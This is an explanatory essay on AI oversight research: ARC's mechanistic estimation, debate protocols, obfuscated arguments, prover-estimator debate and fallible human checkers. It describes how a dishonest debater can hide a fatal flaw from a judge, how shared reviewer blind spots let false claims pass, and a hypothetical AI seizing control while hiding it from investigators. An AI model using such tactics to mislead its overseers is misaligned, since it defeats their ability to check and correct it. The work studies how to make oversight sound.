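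G must also be "mechanistic", which loosely means that it has to deduce the average from the network's structure and may not generalise from examples. Suppose that the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and that G checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimator that relied on sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic one changes its estimate only for those hundred inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects them with the rest. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle cannot yet be fully proved, and the summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by the Center's Jacob Hilton, calls it a conjecture.

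An explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a second version of the claim, in which another algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as it goes, in about the time training takes. G does not check whether the explanation is true. The Center considers this acceptable because the accuracy requirement applies to the whole procedure, averaged over the randomness in training. An overseer would therefore be trusting the procedure that produced the explanation.

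### What the Center has proved

In 2026 the Center published proofs for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, then applies a fixed activation function to each result. The weights are random, as they are before training. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

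Their method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network without running any individual input. It describes the distribution at each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of the units, second-order cumulants describe how the units vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly. At each layer, it calculates how the weights change them and approximates the effect of the activation function. It then takes the average from the last layer's cumulants. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

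Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The algorithm in their first theorem matches sampling. The algorithm in the second takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n, provided that ε² is no larger than order 1/n². Both theorems require that ε shrink no faster than polynomially as n grows. The accuracy is an average over random choices of the weights, so the theorems don't guarantee accuracy for any particular network, let alone one that an adversary has chosen.

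Their experiments used a more common activation function, which the proofs do not yet cover, and networks 256 units wide. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, their errors were 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, they were less accurate than sampling at the highest order of cumulants tested. The algorithm did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually include no such event.

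These networks have not been trained, so they contain no learned knowledge for an overseer to miss. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with very deep networks, narrow networks, and inputs for which we have examples but no formula. They expect that explaining a trained network will require a record of its training. By 2025, the Center's closest work to a trained network was partial progress on a network with two layers of weights, where training adjusts only the second. Wu and colleagues also conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a quantity. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

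Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain the surprising patterns they found. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that a search like gradient descent could do both. He thinks this is less likely than not, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. In replies to comments, he writes that the Center cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that a full account of AlgZoo, a set of very small models, would be a "huge milestone".

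One commenter doubted that even a complete explanation of a network would help with alignment. They argued that whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the situation and the consequences, none of which are in the network's weights. The Alignment Research Center's plans partly support this objection. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists, separately from the explanations, a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. An explanation could help predict that score, but someone would still have to supply the function.

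Christiano describes what an overseer could ask if the programme succeeded. If a chess program stopped trying to win, the estimator would never report this, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall. Similarly, an overseer could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something badly wrong. The estimate would rise sharply if the system were attempting to seize control, unless the system could also hide the attempt from the investigation. Because the question is about what people would observe, the true answer can be reassuring when the facts are not, as with the human simulator and the missing diamond. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down every AI system at the most revealing moment and then investigated. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what overseers need but would still be "far from bulletproof".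 To fix this weakness, the Center would need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe as well as the observations.

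## Proofs that a limited judge can check a stronger system

The Alignment Research Center wants to learn about a system without relying on the system's own answers. Computer scientists have long studied the opposite approach, in which a weak questioner relies on a stronger party's answers but chooses questions that tend to expose lies. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true.

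Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend claims that two scarves which look identical to you have different colours. You can test this claim without seeing the difference yourself. You hold the scarves behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether you swapped. If the colours differ, your friend is right every time, but if they don't, your friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. The test is complete, because a true claim always passes, and very nearly sound, because a false one almost never does.

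In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check any claim in a class called PSPACE by questioning one prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A computer can do very long computations within this limit because it can reuse its memory. A machine with only 100 bits of memory can pass through about 10³⁰ different states before it has to repeat one.

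### Representing a person as an oracle

Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical definition of the computation in dispute, which many tasks lack. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. Whether a clause is right depends on how people would read it, which nobody can write down as a program.

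Proofs about oversight therefore represent the person as a human-judgement oracle, a function that takes a simple question and returns yes or no. Every party can query the oracle, but none can see how it produces its answers. The proofs represent the task as a program that queries the oracle as it runs. For the contract, the program might ask whether each clause is acceptable and output "yes" if every answer is yes. The correct verdict on the contract is, by definition, whatever this program would output. A theorem of this kind can guarantee that a short procedure reaches the verdict a person would have reached by answering every question, but not that the person's answers are good.

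An AI system consults the oracle by predicting, from its training, what a person would answer, whereas the judge asks an actual person. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to limit how many the judge asks.

Shamir's theorem is no longer true in general when the parties can consult an oracle. Its proof depends on rewriting the whole computation as algebra, and an oracle has no known inner workings to rewrite. A result relativises if it stays true whatever oracle the parties can consult. Adding a second prover who argues against the first is one way to get such a result.

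### Halving a dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and the systems improve by playing many such games. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go between experts, where a novice can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end and see who won.

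Irving and colleagues analysed debate by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. If one debater, Alice, makes a single statement before the judge decides, the judge can settle any question in NP, because Alice can supply the evidence for it to check. If her opponent, Bob, may reply, the judge can also settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn lets the judge settle questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. They proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of turns such that optimal play leads to the right answer. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a two-player game.

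A long computation shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose that a bank account starts at a balance everyone agrees on and then goes through 1,048,576 transactions. Alice claims that the final balance is £900, but it is £500. The judge has time to check only one transaction.

The judge asks Alice for the balance at the midpoint, after 524,288 transactions. If her figure is right, the second half starts from a correct balance and ends at a wrong one, so it must contain an error. If her figure is wrong, the first half must contain an error. Bob picks the faulty half, Alice states the balance at its midpoint, and they continue in the same way.

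| Rounds completed | Transactions still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 262,144 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 19 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the judge sees one transaction, the balance before it, and the balance Alice claims after it. The judge can find the error by doing one addition. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have disputed a correct addition and lost.

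Twenty more rounds would be enough for about a trillion transactions, and n rounds are enough for 2ⁿ. A debate of polynomial length can therefore settle the result of a computation with exponentially many steps, if the judge can read a description of the computation's state at any step. This version of the protocol works only if the computation involves no randomness, since otherwise two honest parties could get different results.

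Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They say debate can work in practice only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob wins the dispute over the bank account only if he picks the faulty half every time. He can do so by recalculating the balances, which takes about a million additions. No computer could do the equivalent for a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If Bob's computing power were limited, he might know that Alice's final result is wrong without knowing where she went wrong. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of picking the faulty half 20 times in a row.

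Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately. They had people debate physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could avoid giving precise answers, or use an ambiguous word and decide later what they had meant by it. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano required debaters to state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. They also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know which part of the argument the debate later examined. A debater who shifts position is then likely to contradict the copy.

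These rules did not stop obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. To build one, the dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and if it is false, assuming it should help to support the wrong answer. The debater asserts it and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument is likely to include some false premises, which make a false conclusion easy to defend. Cross-examination can't reveal which premises are false, because the debater never has to find out.

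Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with a test for primes and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no such factor below X and none above it. One of these two statements must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof is wrong without being able to say which. A judge might still recognise the dishonest argument in this example, because finding factors is known to be much harder than checking a proof like the honest debater's.

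Honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. As far as Barnes and Christiano could see, it was possible to build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. A judge could not identify these arguments by their length, because honest arguments were long too. One had about 30 sub-claims when less than half of it had been written out, and the two debaters' probabilities for its final sub-claims differed by at most about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a sub-claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

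Random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, every step the judge checks is correct and one debater insists that there must be an error somewhere, just as in an honest debate.

Barnes and Christiano's trials and worked examples show that people can build such arguments. They did not measure how often the strategy succeeds, and their trials do not show how often a trained AI system would use it. The theoretical consequence is clearer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust only results in a class called MA, which contains problems for which someone can provide a complete proof that an ordinary computer can check with the help of random numbers. This falls short of the hope in 2018 that examining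 a small part of an enormous argument in a debate would be enough to establish the rest.

### Debaters who write out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accepted this limit and asked how little human judgement would be needed given it. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

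Suppose a program takes T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. Alice runs the program and writes out every step. If Bob thinks her result is wrong, he names one step. The judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person if it calls for a human judgement. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the program himself. Obfuscation doesn't help Alice because she has to follow a program that both sides know, rather than choosing her own way to divide up the argument.

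Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this procedure always gives the right verdict if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, only slightly more than running the program takes. The number of human judgements is constant, so it is the same for a ten-page contract as for a ten-thousand-page one. The theorem also covers cases where Alice has to find the solution herself and supply it with an argument, which the program checks step by step.

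People don't always agree, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer "yes" with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. When Alice leaves out a study, she must also predict what share of people would see such a flaw. If she says three-quarters and Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

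This theorem requires the final verdict to be insensitive to small changes in the oracle's probabilities. If every probability changes by at most some small amount, the chance of a "yes" verdict must change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with T, though it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million answers to a single disputed question when K is 1. Those constants are convenient for a proof, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different ones. But the theorem doesn't show that a small panel is enough.

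The honest side is also only guaranteed to win 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict improves the odds. If the debates are independent, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that it needs a written record of the reasoning. Alice has to set out her reasoning in steps that a person could judge, and the record has to be short enough for her to write and for Bob to check. A person with enough time could read the whole record and reach the verdict without a debate. The protocol therefore can't check answers that a system reaches without such reasoning, as AlphaFold may do. Barnes and Christiano had made a similar point about human experts, who are often justified in being 90% sure of something that they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Prover-estimator debate,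 a later protocol, is designed to avoid the need for a full record.

The theorems also assume that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the debaters can't, or if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge who checks only one step still has to find out which step to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count every bit the judge reads from the question and the debate. They consider computations written as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one.

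Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob either accepts her result or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate Bob named and 3 more for the value Alice claimed for it and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 23. For a circuit with s gates, the total is log₂ s + 3 bits.

The same method works when the judge's own task is long. The transcript of a debate about a PSPACE problem can take the judge polynomial time to evaluate. Alice can do this evaluation for the judge and write down each step, and Bob can then point to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE while the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. Conversely, any problem that a judge can settle by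 reading so few bits is in PSPACE if we allow one fixed hint of polynomial length for each length of question.

No protocol could let the judge read far fewer bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has fewer than 2ᵏ possible places to look. If the answer may depend on any of a million bits in the question, the judge has to be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

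Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that judging a question of a million bits requires reading a minimum of only about 20 bits, however complex the problem. Under their method, the number of bits the judge reads depends on the size of the circuit that represents the judge. If this circuit has n² gates, where n is the question's length in bits, the judge still reads only 43 bits.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they do not address obfuscated arguments. They also measure how much the judge must read, but not how hard the judgement is. The judge in the proof only checks three bits against a truth table, whereas a person deciding whether a contract clause is fair may need to know much of the rest of the contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values and debaters with limited computing power among the open problems.

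### Checking a single system

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which has to be truthful. They ask whether one prover is enough if the verifier has access to an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that this is impossible for computations in general. For example, if the result is whether the oracle gives an odd or even number of "yes" answers, one wrong answer reverses it, so a verifier who trusts nobody has to check every answer.

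Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover records every oracle query in the computation, with its answer, and sends the verifier checksums that make the record hard to alter later. They then run an interactive proof in which the verifier needs to see only a few entries. The verifier checks the answers in those entries against the real oracle, and also checks that the queries are the ones the computation should have made. If the prover passes, its record is probably close to the true one, in which case robustness ensures that it gives the true result.

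Suppose a computation uses a million human judgements, and changing up to 1% of them can't affect the result. A prover who claims a false result must then have falsified more than 1% of the record of those judgements. A verifier who checks 500 entries at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one false entry. The number of checks needed depends on the share of judgements that can change without affecting the result, not on the length of the record.

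If later questions depend on earlier answers, the number of checks also grows with the number of layers of dependence. Chen and colleagues can avoid this growth by accepting a weaker form of soundness, which relies on cryptography and holds only against provers limited to polynomial time. Assuming that limit may be acceptable for AI systems, since their computing power is limited.

They argue that it is natural to require human judgement to be robust. People make mistakes, so a result that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. A designer can make the judgement more robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

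This stops working for the contract. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras chose that example because a misplaced comma can cost millions. If one bad clause in 10,000 makes the whole contract unacceptable, the computation is not robust. A verifier who checks 500 clauses at random has a 5% chance of finding the bad one. In a debate, Bob could point straight to it, as long as he could find it and was trying to win.

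Chen and colleagues prove that a single question can be enough when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A prover who lies about such an oracle is therefore wrong almost everywhere, and one random check will probably expose the lie. Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases, which can be converted into low-degree polynomials by a standard method. There is no reason to expect human judgement to have this structure.

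Another limit of their method for robust computations is that everyone must agree on the whole computation, as an explicit circuit, before the proof starts. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, contrast this with debates in which the debaters divide up a claim as they go.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

All these theorems treat a person's answers to simple questions as the standard of correctness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who can make mistakes. A language model makes a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the person questions the model and checks its reply. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or a fixed number of rounds runs out first.

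The guarantee rests on two error rates in each round. One is q, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly. The other is the chance that the person performs the check incorrectly. If c is a lower limit on the chance of performing it correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

A running total starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this number. If the person accepts only when the total reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model says. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over the rounds, of c and the chance that the model gives an adequate reply.

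Random sampling can supply q. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that must meet a list of requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks a requirement, an organiser who checks one at random finds the fault with a probability of at least one divided by the number of requirements. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, an organiser who makes no mistakes needs 299 random checks to bring the chance of accepting it down to 5%. Going through the whole list once would take about a third as many checks. If the organiser makes a mistake in one check in a hundred, the number of random checks rises to 302, and a correct schedule is guaranteed only about a 5% chance of acceptance.

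Small checks work better when each one tests the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. A person can multiply the matrices again, which is exact but laborious, or use Freivalds' check, which multiplies both the matrices and their claimed product by the same random vector and compares the results. A wrong product passes each such check at most half the time. In their example, five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee that a correct product passes at least 91% of the time. Multiplying again with the same total effort gives 6.2% and 94%, missing their 5% target for false acceptance. However, they assumed the figures for mental effort, and direct multiplication also meets the target if its assumed load is halved.

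Suppose that a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability 0.2, that an incorrectly performed check always passes it, and that reviewers perform checks correctly 87.5% of the time. A false claim then passes each check with probability 1 − 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.3. If errors in different checks are independent, it passes five checks with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.00243. A reviewer who aims for a false acceptance rate of at most 5% can stop after three passes, because 0.3³ = 0.027.

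The same average reliability can arise in a very different way. Suppose that one reviewer in ten misunderstands the rule that the claim breaks and never checks that rule correctly, while the other nine check correctly 97.2% of the time. The average is still 87.5%, and a false claim still passes its first check with probability 0.3.

| Checks by the same reviewer | Chance that a false claim passes all of them, with independent errors | The same chance, if one reviewer in ten has a blind spot |
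|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.00243 | 0.1005 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.1000 |

With the blind spot, a false claim is about 41 times as likely to survive five checks, and further checks by the same reviewer cannot bring the probability below 0.1. A reviewer who stops after three checks has an 11% chance of accepting the false claim, more than twice the target.

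This is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. The theorem doesn't assume that rounds are independent, but it does require the error rates to hold after every possible conversation history, and here they don't. After a false claim has passed four checks, the reviewer very probably has the blind spot, and the claim has a 98% chance of passing the fifth. If the reviewer used correct figures for each round, the running total would never exceed 10. Acceptance at the 5% level requires 20, so the rule would reject every claim, true or false.

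Using a different reviewer for each check solves the problem if the reviewers' blind spots are independent, but not if they all learned the rule from the same faulty manual or are copies of one AI model. Majority voting, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a way to make human judgement robust, also fails when most of the voters share the error. Zhang and colleagues leave error rates to be justified separately for each application, including against a model that chooses its replies to mislead. The average reviewer's error rate on typical claims is not an adequate justification when the system chooses the claims.

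## Proofs for arguments too long to check in full

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out all her reasoning, which may be impossible for a long argument. Suppose a claim rests on 99 sub-claims, each of these rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99. The lowest level then has 970,299 claims. The original form of debate expands only one branch at a time, but Bob has to pick the branch that contains the error, and he can't find that branch if the argument is obfuscated.

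In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed Bob's task from looking for the error to estimating how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. They call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator, and compare the debate to the review of a large change to a program. A reviewer often can't find the bugs, but can tell from the structure of the code where they are likely to be and ask for tests of those parts.

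### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the verdicts on sub-claims into a verdict on the claim. For example, the claim might count as true if most of its sub-claims are true. The debate then has these steps:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into sub-claims.
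3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false sub-claims. These figures imply a probability for each sub-claim and a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability for the claim differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses them.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
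6. After d divisions, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the last sub-claim is too low or too high, and a person judges the sub-claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between Bob's probability and the verdict, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ in each round, where ρ measures how sensitive Alice's arguments are allowed to be, so the human judgement at the end counts most. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, equal on average to the probability Bob gave to her answer, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹. In the last round, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the person to judge, so she can't tailor it to the debate.

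Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on 100 sub-claims all being true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have a 1% chance of picking the false one. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. This is consistent with his opening estimate that the claim is false, so Alice can't gain by pointing to an inconsistency. If she picks a sub-claim and says that 99% is too low, a person will find it true 99 times in 100. She gains 0.01 each of those times and loses 0.99 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Saying that 99% is too high does no better. Alice could gain on average only if she knew more than Bob about where the error was.

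### How much the estimator has to compute

Bob can do this without knowing which sub-claims are true, much as a bookmaker can break even without knowing which horse will win if no customer knows which odds are wrong. Suppose someone draws answers to the sub-claims at random, using Bob's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that, on average over many questions, no quick test based on Alice's abilities can distinguish these answers from the true ones.

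The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a bad one and corrects him. At first, Bob gives every combination of answers the same probability. If a test within Alice's abilities exposes his errors by more than a small amount δ, his probabilities move slightly in the direction the test indicates, and the search for a test begins again. This is a form of gradient descent, and a standard theorem limits the number of corrections to a multiple of 2^q/δ², where q is the number of sub-claims. The limit doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are. Bob's finished strategy consists only of these corrections, and each one uses Alice's strategy, so the computation he needs is a multiple of hers even if the true answers are far beyond what either could work out.

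That multiple can be very large, because the bound on the size of Bob's strategy grows with q × 2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for q = 3 sub-claims and more than 10⁹¹ for q = 99. The theorem is therefore useful only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts at a time. Nobody can carry out the corrections as described, because each one requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob, but training would have to find it another way.

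Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the protocol, asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the proof assumes two debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could steer the argument in ways that Bob could not counter. This is the condition of informed oversight, applied to the estimator instead of the human judge.

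### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Bob can also be the dishonest one. Suppose a person can judge a single paper, and the claim is that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a certain method. One division is enough, so d = 1. With ρ = 4, the opening reward is at most 1/16 of a point, the consistency of Bob's estimates is worth up to 1/4, and the person's judgement is worth up to 1.

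Alice correctly says that the claim is true, but Bob says that it is certainly false. Bob can then either give accurate probabilities for the papers, which contradicts his first estimate, or invent enough doubt about them to eliminate the majority. If 66 papers support the method, he has to treat 17 of them as wrong, which means giving each of the 66 a 26% chance of being wrong. If only 50 support it, he has to treat one as wrong, and a 2% chance for each is enough.

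| What Bob does | Alice's average points, 66 of 99 papers in support | Alice's average points, 50 of 99 papers in support |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Calls the claim false, then tells the truth about the papers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls the claim false and spreads doubt over the supporting papers | 0.26 | 0.02 |

With 66 papers, Bob does best by telling the truth, but with 50 he does best by lying. Alice then gets less than a third of what she would get against an honest Bob, even though everything she said was true.

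The theorem excludes the second case by requiring the division of the claim into sub-claims to be stable. Suppose Bob's probability for each sub-claim is wrong by at most ε. The division is ρ-stable if the verdict based on his probabilities is wrong with probability at most ρε. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, ρ is 66/17, or about 4, but if only 50 do, ρ is 50. If a claim requires all of its q sub-claims to be true, ρ is q.

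The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint, which had defined stability by conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance Bob gives to one sub-claim after assuming answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which are the chances he gives to each sub-claim on its own. The two can differ greatly. If Bob says that exactly one of 50 papers is wrong, each has a 2% marginal chance of being wrong, but the last has a 100% conditional chance of being wrong if we assume that the first 49 are right. Small marginal errors can therefore hide a large error about the combination of sub-claims, and the corrected definition requires the verdict to withstand such hidden errors.

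The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her divisions are ρ-stable, she can average at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob of the size described above who limits her average to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin η. A smaller margin requires a larger Bob.

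Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because only completeness depends on stability. If Alice's arguments are unstable, the overseer may fail to reward correct answers, but a suitable Bob still prevents her from gaining by giving wrong ones.

The safety guarantee concerns Alice's average points, which indicate how often she answers correctly if Bob plays well against her. She may still win individual debates with wrong answers. The difference in average points between a reliable prover and a less reliable one can also be small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover who is always right can average at least 0.0039 points, while one who is right 90% of the time is limited to 0.0035 plus η. η must be well below 0.0004 to tell them apart. The bound on Bob's size grows with 1/η², which is 100 million when η is 0.0001.

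### Whether training would lead to honest answers

Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore analyse a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob makes his best reply. Alice chooses the strategy that earns her the most given that reply. They prove that she then answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, as long as she fails to answer the sub-claims on at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions and fails to keep her divisions stable on at most the same share. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a guarantee of 95% correct answers allows each condition to fail on at most one question in 25,600.

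To approach this equilibrium in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob, the estimator, several times for each update to Alice, the prover, so that she always faces a near-best reply. Guan and Hou tried a version of this with small language models in *When Debate Fails* (2026). The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages of several thousand words, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover hardly changed, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

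Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through training, and say that larger models alone would not remove it. Their experiment can't settle this, because their largest model had eight billion parameters and trained for only 120 rounds, the debates were shallow, and no test contained a deliberately hidden flaw. They also trained the estimator on labels for the sub-claims, which an overseer would not have for tasks beyond human ability. The results show that the protocol doesn't work automatically, but provide little evidence about whether it would work with capable models.

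### Checking where a lie would have to be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, keeps the requirement of stability but replaces Bob's probabilities with random checks. In Li and colleagues' example, an AI system writes a social-science paper and has to defend a modelling assumption by showing that most of the published papers support it. Suppose Alice reports that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption. If the claim that most do is false, at most 49 support it, so she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even without any idea of which papers she misreported, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of picking a misreported one.

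If Alice instead reports that 50 papers support the assumption, one misreport may change the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it is only one in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and if he does, she loses.

In each round, Alice divides the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ for this division. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer in the next round. At the lowest level, a person judges one sub-claim, and Alice wins if the judgement matches her answer.

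Bob can also use the calculation of ρ to choose which sub-claims to check. He gives every sub-claim a weight, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity, which computer scientists already used to study how many questions an algorithm must ask. This sum equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

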